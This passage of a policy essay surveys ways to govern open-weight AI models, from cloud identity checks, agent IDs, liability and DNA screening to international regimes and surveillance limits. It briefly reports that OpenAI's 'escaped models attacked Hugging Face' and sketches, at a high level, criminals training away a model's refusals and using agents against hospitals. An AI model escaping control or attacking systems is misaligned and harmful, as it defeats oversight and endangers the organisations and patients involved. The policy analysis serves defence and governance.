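A computing provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it doesn't normally inspect what the customer runs. The usual proposal, modeled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, would require the provider to check the identity of large customers and report suspicious activity to the government.

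In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any deal that could lead to a foreigner training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this duty would have applied if a company knew of such a deal or was aware of a high probability of one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and President Trump rescinded one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

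The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives operators a strong reason to find out where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers long after it bought its chips. But the rule is aimed at Chinese companies that use a lot of computing, and it does not cover criminals who use a little. Twenty H100 chips, enough to hold Kimi K3 in memory, score about 317,000 points on the rule's scale, under 3% of its threshold of 12 million.

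Kembery would let people rent modest amounts of computing power anonymously and ask for their identity or purpose above a set threshold. He has in mind marketplaces such as Akash, where strangers rent out spare chips, and he would let governments shut down any that refused to comply. Akash offered only 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2024, which is negligible for training a frontier model. If they were all the 80-gigabyte version, though, they had enough memory for four copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A threshold low enough to cover anyone running one copy of Kimi K3 would also cover many university laboratories and small businesses.

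Computing providers can't see what people do on their own machines. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on a personal device. These models trail the best large open-weight models by roughly five to eight months, so checks on rented chips would be useful for about that long after the large models gain each new capability.

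### Sites that host weights

The operator of a hosting site can see which files are public, who uploaded them and how often people download them. It can remove a model, or make users identify themselves and accept conditions before they download it. Hugging Face already lets developers set such conditions but doesn't require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to accept and process reports of illegal content. That helps only where another law makes the model illegal, and no EU law does so merely because a model is dangerously capable.

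Removal works best before a model becomes popular. Kembery describes GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts, which people had downloaded nearly 1,500 times before it disappeared from Hugging Face. Hosting sites also have too many models to inspect each one closely. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. A regulator could concentrate on the few that are both very capable and widely downloaded. Kembery expects users to move elsewhere if Hugging Face becomes too strict, though some casual users probably wouldn't bother.

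Some politicians want to go further and ban open weights. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on which act the law forbids:

- **Publishing.** A government can punish a developer on its own territory. It has little hold over a developer abroad, and an American law might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.
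- **Hosting.** Courts can order sites to delete files and internet providers to block foreign sites. People could still share the files through BitTorrent or on a hard drive.
- **Business use.** Auditors and customers can check which models a company runs, and most companies would obey. Criminals would not.
- **Possession.** This is the only version that addresses the copies people already have. Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, so the police would have to search private computers on a huge scale.

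The ban on business use is therefore the easiest version to enforce, but it mostly affects people who were never going to attack anyone. Brookings argues that banning Chinese models would also weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares such a ban to the US tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars. A foreign ministry that runs its own copy of a model would lose that independence if its government joined the ban, and could ignore the ban otherwise.

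In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) thought the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, but doesn't by itself stop anyone from downloading their models.

### Agents that act online

Once a model is running on private hardware, outsiders may first notice it when it does something on the internet. An AI agent can open accounts, send messages, buy things and start further agents, and its victims may have no idea whose it is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose three tools for tracing agents and judging whether to trust them:

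- **Identity binding** links an agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.
- **Agent IDs** distinguish one running copy of a model from the others and can connect it to any sub-agents it creates.
- **Certificates** attached to the ID make claims that others can check, such as which tools the agent may use.

A user account doesn't identify a specific AI agent, because one user can run many. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that an outsider has hijacked. Investigators need to know which agent it was before they can decide who is liable.

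Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it when there is a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They also warn that leaked IDs could help attackers choose targets, and that certificates can mislead. For example, websites with one well-known privacy certificate turned out to be less trustworthy than those without it.

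Honest businesses would identify their agents if banks, shops and platforms refused to deal with anonymous ones, though some would need a further incentive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal, in which basic registration gives an agent a unique number. Fuller registration records the agent's purpose, responsible deployer and level of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return.

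China has gone furthest towards a national system for identifying agents. In June 2026 it released seven standards for connecting agents, which cover how agents identify themselves (Li 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues 2026) describes an identity service due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center can link an agent to a pseudonym but not to a person. Businesses that deal with the agent learn neither, and an investigator needs both agencies to cooperate to trace an agent to a person.

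Some of the system's builders wrote this account, so they have an interest in presenting the system well, but they are frank about its weaknesses. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. A criminal can have someone else register his agent. Each online service decides whether to require the credential, so an agent without one can still use services that don't require it.

Other governments have done less. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would have the standards agency NIST choose or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Since August 2026, EU rules have required providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). A victim would still not learn from this disclosure who sent the AI.

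*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace an agent to an account without requiring registration. An investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, into something the agent is about to read. If the agent uses a model on a company's servers, the string passes through that company's records. The investigator tells the company roughly when this happened, and the company searches its logs for the string to find the account. A cautious criminal could rewrite incoming text to remove odd strings, so the researchers also developed markers based on a message's topic, tone or layout, which the agent needs to do its task. These markers survived rewriting in the researchers' tests.

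The method also works for open-weight models if a hosting company runs the model and keeps logs, but not if the agent's operator runs the model himself. IDs have a similar limit. A bank can turn away an agent that has no ID, but this doesn't stop an agent from breaking into the bank's systems through a software flaw.

### Liability and insurance

A court can deter carelessness without any official seeing the model in advance, because the victim brings the case. If a downloaded model causes harm, the victim could sue up to three parties: the company that trained it, whoever modified it and whoever used it.

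The law on liability for published models is unsettled. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement a product liability directive that treats software as a product and holds anyone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a modified model is therefore probably exempt, while a company like Moonshot, which also sells access to its models, may not be. Even where the directive applies, the victim has to show that a defect in the model caused the harm, which is hard if a criminal deliberately removed its safeguards.

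The law is even less certain for users of agents. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary law still applies, but courts are only starting to work out how. In an American case described by Baker McKenzie (2026), a court would not accept, at an early stage, that an agent automatically shares its user's permission to enter a platform. The resulting injunction is on hold during an appeal. For deliberate attacks, a presidential order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking.

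Even clear liability rules fail if the defendant can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets modifies a model, and the result has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the start-up can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though this would prevent $100 million of expected harm.

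Compulsory insurance would help. If the start-up had to carry $1 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be about $10 million, and it would charge at least that much unless the start-up took the $1 million precaution. The United States has a somewhat similar system for nuclear power, in which each large reactor must have $500 million of private cover and all the operators share the cost of a bigger accident. There are fewer than a hundred such reactors, and each needs a licence. A similar rule could cover frontier developers because there are few of them, but too many people download their models for it to cover those users as well.

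Insurers also need to be willing to sell the cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A government could instead reward developers for taking care. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. Safe harbors usually protect companies from some legal claims if they meet set conditions. Neither insurance nor a safe harbor would deter a criminal who expects never to be found.

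### Screening orders for DNA

Anyone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialised companies. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to order that DNA. The supplier doesn't need to know whether the customer used AI, so these checks still work after all of a model's safeguards have been removed.

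Many of the large suppliers belong to an industry group whose members have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Governments have added little compulsion:

- **United States.** A framework from 2024 tells researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. It never covered private buyers.
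- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024. Suppliers may ignore it.
- **European Union.** The Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

Voluntary screening has performed badly in at least one test. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that they had, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus for an organisation that does no laboratory work. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own, but the suppliers should have questioned the orders.

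AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that protein-design software could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers can install this kind of ordinary software update in weeks, but it has no effect on orders placed with suppliers that don't screen.

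Benchtop machines that make DNA leave another gap, because their owners may no longer need to order short sequences from a supplier. The 2024 American framework asks the machines' manufacturers to screen too. Screening also doesn't stop someone from stealing a pathogen from a laboratory or collecting it from nature.

### Incident reports

An incident report comes too late for the first victim, but it can warn others and show regulators which models criminals use. Existing reporting duties fall mainly on developers. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would reach that threshold only after training on about 160 trillion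 tokens, probably far more than Moonshot used. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

These laws suit closed models better than open-weight ones, whose developers may learn of an attack from the news. Victims know more about the attack. The EU's NIS2 directive gives important organisations, such as power companies and hospitals, 24 hours to send an early warning of a serious cyber incident and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. But it doesn't require them to report which AI model the attacker used, and they often couldn't identify it.

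Incident reports are much more useful when someone combines them. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company was investigating an intruder while OpenAI separately investigated odd behaviour in one of its tests. Chocron and colleagues point out that nobody identified the attacker until the two investigations were linked. An office that received reports from both victims and developers could connect such cases faster, but only if companies notice their incidents and admit them promptly, which OpenAI has not always done.

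### The six points compared

| Point | What a regulator can see | Who would enforce | What it misses | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing providers | Customer, number of chips, hours | Commerce Department, through the providers | Small rentals; private hardware | US rule on large Chinese customers; general identity checks only proposed |
| Hosting sites | Public files, uploaders, downloads | The sites, courts | Existing copies; private sharing | Sites' own policies; EU duty to handle reports of illegal content |
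| Agents | ID where a service demands one; logs of hosted models | Platforms, hosting companies, police | Self-hosted agents that avoid ID checks | Chinese standards; US bill; EU duty to disclose AI |
| Liability and insurance | Harm, after a victim sues | Courts, insurers | Defendants who can't pay or be found | Ordinary law; new EU product rules due in December |
| DNA screening | Sequence and customer | Suppliers, research funders | Suppliers that don't screen; other kinds of attack | Mostly voluntary; EU law proposed |
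| Incident reports | Harm and near misses | State and EU regulators | Incidents that nobody notices or links to AI | California and EU duties, mainly for large developers |

### One attempt, from download to harm

Suppose a man with some scientific training wants to make a dangerous virus and downloads a strong open-weight model. The hosting site records the download, but nothing distinguishes it from many thousands of others. He rents a large machine for a weekend and trains away the model's refusals. The provider has his payment details, but the job is far too small to trigger any reporting rule. He then questions the model for weeks, and nobody else sees the conversations.

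Next he uses an agent to buy equipment. If a seller demands an ID, he can place the order himself. Then he orders DNA, and for the first time a company has to look at what he is asking for. If it screens properly, it may refuse the order and call the police. If the order goes through, the remaining obstacle is the difficulty of the laboratory work. A lawsuit afterwards would recover almost nothing, and an incident report would mainly help to stop the next attempt.

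An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on screening the DNA order. If the computing provider has a 5% chance of catching him, the agent check 10% and the DNA supplier 70%, and these chances are independent, at least one check catches him about 74% of the time. Without the DNA check, that falls to about 15%.

Extorting money from hospitals with the same model doesn't require DNA or other materials that a supplier could refuse to sell. An attacker can rent or buy the hardware, remove the model's refusals and have agents look for hospitals that haven't installed last month's updates. Apart from the hospitals' own defences, the most likely obstacle is a report from the first victim that reaches the second in time.

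## Whether states can agree and enforce without excessive power

National authorities can mostly take down a model or fine its developer only within their own borders, but a published model can be downloaded from other countries. If Brazil, India and the United States all banned the release of models that could help make a virus, and a company in a fourth country published one, people in all four could download it the same afternoon. Governments therefore need a common rule on releases and some way to enforce it, but a system strong enough to enforce the rule everywhere might also be dangerous to live under.

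### The weakest participant

Suppose five states each have a company that could build such a model. A state that restricts releases loses sales and influence worth 2 units. If any company publishes its model, every state suffers harm worth 10 units, including the states that restricted releases.

A state that is sure of the other four should restrict too, because it then loses 2 units instead of 10. If it expects even one of them to publish, it should save its 2 units, since the harm will come anyway. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would gain by cheating whatever the others did, but it requires a lot of trust. Restricting is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others restrict is above 20% (2 divided by 10). If the others decide independently, a state needs this much confidence in each one:

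| States able to publish | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 92% |

Cheaper training adds to the number of states able to publish, so agreement is probably easier now than it will be later.

One indifferent state can also spoil the agreement. If the fifth state expects to lose only 1 unit from a release, perhaps because it gains influence by giving models away, it will publish regardless of what the others do. The other four would each gain 8 units from a complete restriction, so they could easily give it slightly more than 1 unit, which would be enough to change its mind. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to build such weapons, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear power.

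The example exaggerates the damage from a single release, because the next-best developer's model is usually weaker or later. Without Chinese models, the lag in early December 2026 would have been nearly twice as long, so an agreement among only some states could still gain time. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state acting alone may face the same hazards from other states' systems after weakening its own industry.

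### Three regimes for the major powers

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, look for arrangements that could restrain armies as well as companies. They consider professional norms and national standards useful but too weak once AI affects the balance of power, because a government that expects a military advantage will cut corners. That leaves three regimes that states could agree on, or domination by one country.

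The first regime is nonproliferation with norms of use, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+. They find that it is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. Under this regime, a few major powers keep the technology, agree on how they will use it, deny it to everyone else, and compensate the others with some of its benefits, such as access over the internet. It needs relatively little inspection, since monitoring goods that cross a border is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. Major powers also tend to favor it because it preserves their lead.

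Nonproliferation regimes tend to weaken over time. Companies lobby to sell to excluded countries, and major powers make exceptions for friendly states. CoCom, the West's strict Cold War export control system, gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement once the Soviet threat had gone.

The second regime is a set of verified limits that bind the major powers too. States might enforce the limits themselves with an outside monitor, or let an international agency stop a large training run. Such limits would cover accidents during development, which NPT+ leaves to each member of the club. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because its signatories had nuclear weapons, saw little military use for biological ones and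 included no means of verification. The Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences when such defences began to look workable.

Verified limits work only if inspectors discover a violation and states stop it before the violator gains a decisive advantage. They may be able to do this when the violation is a secret training run, which takes months and thousands of chips, but not when someone downloads Kimi K3 in three and a half hours and rents 20 chips.

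Limits could also backfire. If AI development has strong economies of scale, the leaders might pull so far ahead without limits that no one would try to compete with them. Limits would instead hold several rivals at the same point, each close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

The third regime is an international monopoly. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the American government, argued that inspection alone could never make rival nations feel secure. It proposed that an international authority control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. The plan failed. A version for AI would give one international body control of the most advanced chips and the sole right to train the most powerful models. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what each national training run was for, because only that body could train such models.

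Giving one international body a monopoly on frontier AI reduces the inspection needed but requires more trust than the other regimes, because any state that captured the body would gain enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring several powers to approve each training run with a digital key, or putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them. They also concede that if even modest AI can help people make biological weapons, the monopoly would not be enough and some global verification would be necessary. Published weights create much the same problem, since the monopoly might own the best model while thousands of people ran one from two years earlier.

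They conclude that it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible. For the narrower aim of keeping dangerous models from terrorists, NPT+ has the best chance because it requires the major powers to give up the least. But it would have to restrict model releases by those powers' own companies, a problem that did not arise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Public laboratories and overlapping authorities

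Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, proposed a different kind of institution in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He wants a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to study AI safety and prepare defences against dangerous AI systems. With several laboratories, the effort would survive the failure or capture of one. The laboratories would need to be independent of companies and of any single government, and to keep some of their defensive work secret so that attackers couldn't plan around it.

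Unlike the three regimes, this network would still have a purpose after a dangerous model had spread, and it would need much less power over other people. But its staff could hardly prepare for the next generation of attacks without building or obtaining very capable models, so each laboratory would be another place from which weights might leak. Its defences would also face the same delays as any others. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and a public laboratory that found more flaws would add to the backlog.

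The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied arrangements with no single authority at the top, which they called polycentric. *Modular Politics* (2020) describes these as "nested, overlapping, and competing divisions of power". For example, a city, a water company and a regional court might all govern parts of the same river. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) contrasts polycentric governance with single-centre governance, which treats governments as the only relevant actors and keeps their territories separate. AI governance in 2026 is already polycentric, since the EU, California, chip exporters, DNA suppliers and model repositories each control something that the others don't.

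*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) finds that a central body has more political power and is easier for states to take part in, but is also slower and more brittle. With many bodies, one mistake or one captured institution is therefore less likely to bring down the whole system. But *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) notes that these bodies compete for constituents, which is a drawback when the constituents are developers looking for the laxest rules.

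The best-known successes Ostrom studied were fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where users could watch one another and keep strangers out. Nobody can do either with a published model file. Overlapping authorities therefore work well for checks after release, where a DNA supplier may stop someone whom a hosting site missed. They work poorly for limits on release, which fail if any one authority fails to enforce them.

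| Design | Members | Powers | What it verifies | When weights are already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | Major powers, with benefits for the states they exclude | Export controls, sanctions, aid | Movement of chips and other inputs | The club can protect only the next capability |
| Verified limits | Every state with large data centres | Caps on development; perhaps stopping training runs | Large computing jobs | Jobs that run or modify the model are too small to detect |
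| International monopoly | All states, through one body | Sole control of advanced chips and training | That nobody is building a rival facility | The body stays ahead, but the older model is still dangerous |
| Bengio's laboratories | Several public laboratories under multilateral oversight | Research and defence | The laboratories' own conduct | Still useful if defences reach people in time |
| Overlapping authorities | States, cities, companies, professional bodies | Whatever each already has | Each one's own part, such as DNA orders | Later checks still work, with gaps between them |

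### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, but the two governments have seldom held official talks about AI. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

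The United States and China settled some of the details when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

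On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

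When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump publicly opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement concerns armies, so it would not affect a criminal with a downloaded model. The leaders' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

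The incident channel could still be valuable. In July, OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. The channel is easy to accept because it gives nobody power over anyone else, but this also means it can't stop a release.

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects four essays in which American and Chinese experts suggest what their governments might do next. The experts belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines, so that criminals can't turn to the less restrictive country's models. He also proposes sharing information about people who try to misuse AI and setting up a crisis hotline, which would help if a terrorist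 group disguised an attack using one country's models as an attack by the other country's government.

Chan's proposals work best for models that stay on a company's servers, because a developer can't enforce the guidelines or spot misuse on downloaded copies. The governments would have to extend the guidelines to decisions about publishing weights. Brookings lists the approach to open models among the unsettled questions for the official dialogue.

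The other three authors support cooperation but are more cautious about what it can achieve. Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier to verify. Qi Haotian would begin with small, practical steps and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because these could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation between two countries is not enough, because attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere.

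Zheng attributes the success in keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists to control of materials, each government's responsibility for the companies and people in its territory, and a consensus among major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He warns that this experience can't simply be copied for AI. Control of materials clearly can't be, but the other two factors look more promising. If China accepted responsibility for what its companies publish, that would close the largest gap in any agreement on AI releases, and the United States would have to accept the same responsibility.

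In July, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes as one of the channels China uses to promote its open models directly to governments. Members that join to get models and training have little reason to vote for limits on releases, but the organisation could be a useful place to offer the compensation that such limits would require.

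*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines why policy has not kept up with the spread of open models to malicious groups. The study comes from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which can advise governments but has no power over them.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game. An agreement between these two companies would slow frontier development without binding the developers that publish the strongest open-weight models, so those models would probably be less far behind the frontier.

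### Surveillance that could outlast its purpose

Even a complete international agreement would not remove the copies that people already have. To find everyone who misuses one, the authorities would have to see what people do on private computers and in private laboratories. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watched the recordings and alerted human officers to anything suspicious. He offered the tag as an illustration of what extreme prevention might involve. He also warned that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

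Even an honest government would make many mistakes with such a system. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to cause mass destruction. If the system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about eight million innocent ones. Officers would have to investigate about a thousand innocent people for every dangerous one, or punish people without investigating.

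A dishonest government would find the system even more useful, because it could use the same recordings that identify a bomb-maker to find a journalist's source or a meeting of the opposition. Opponents would have nowhere to regroup, which is why Buterin fears such a regime could last forever. Unlike a mistaken restriction on a model, which can be lifted, a mistaken system of total surveillance might leave nobody with the power to end it.

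Governments can abuse their power over AI without total surveillance. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the June order against Anthropic had a plausible legal basis, but he criticised it as a letter without standards that rested on disputed facts. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. The officials may have been sincerely worried about cyberattacks, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was meant to protect the public or to punish a company the officials disliked.

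### Whether limits on the enforcers would hold

**Published standards** would make that kind of favouritism easier to see. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". If a law had named the abilities that justify a block and the tests that detect them, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why a jailbreak that also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mattered only on Anthropic's model. Part of the standard would have to stay secret, because a full list of test questions about pathogens would help terrorists and anyone trying to cheat on the tests. An outside panel with security clearance could check the secret part, but the public would have to trust the panel.

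**Judicial review** is weak under the Export Control Reform Act, the law that the government used in June. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Courts are also slow. The first lawsuit against the order came 11 days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In secret courts, judges usually hear only the government's side. The American court that approves surveillance of foreign agents refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2013, though it also made the government change some applications.

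Court review works better when the government wants to stop a company from publishing weights. A judge can take two weeks to decide, and the company can still publish if it wins. The delay does the company some harm, but neither side suffers a permanent loss. Two weeks without a service that hospitals already rely on could do serious harm, so if the government orders a company to suspend one, a court should have to approve the order within days.

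**Expiry dates** force a government to justify its powers again, but renewal can become routine. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress also set an expiry date for Section 702, a major surveillance power, and extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An order restricting a model could instead lapse when equally capable weights become public, since it would then restrict customers without keeping the capability from attackers. If public weights lag by a few months, many orders would end quickly.

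Experts from both countries support a **narrow scope**. Qi would concentrate on specific dangers such as attacks on infrastructure and the design of pathogens, and Zheng stresses that the aim should be to restrict terrorists' access rather than either country's progress. But a rule with a narrow purpose can still come to cover many people as training gets cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every 8.4 months. If that continues, a rule that covers training runs with $140 million of computing today would have to cover runs with about $1 million in five years, which many universities and ordinary companies could afford. If a legislature kept the rule narrow instead, it would stop working.

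**Verification that reveals little** would let states check each other without exposing their secrets. This matters because inspection can threaten the state being inspected. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal", since a cyberweapon loses most of its value when the enemy knows about it.

One method uses a sealed area inside a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which protects code and data even from the chip's owner. In principle, the chip could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model or its training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the method still needs research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. Each side also has to trust the chip's maker, and China may not trust Nvidia.

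*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world, which inspectors could later compare with what the operator had declared. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors. But the method would not find a data centre that its owner never declared, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

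These methods could limit what inspectors learn about a few hundred large data centres, whose owners are known and have lawyers. They offer much less protection to ordinary people if a government searches for small users of a downloaded model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify agreements through specialised AI chips, leaves consumer graphics chips out of its scope. Including them would extend inspections from data centres to people's homes.
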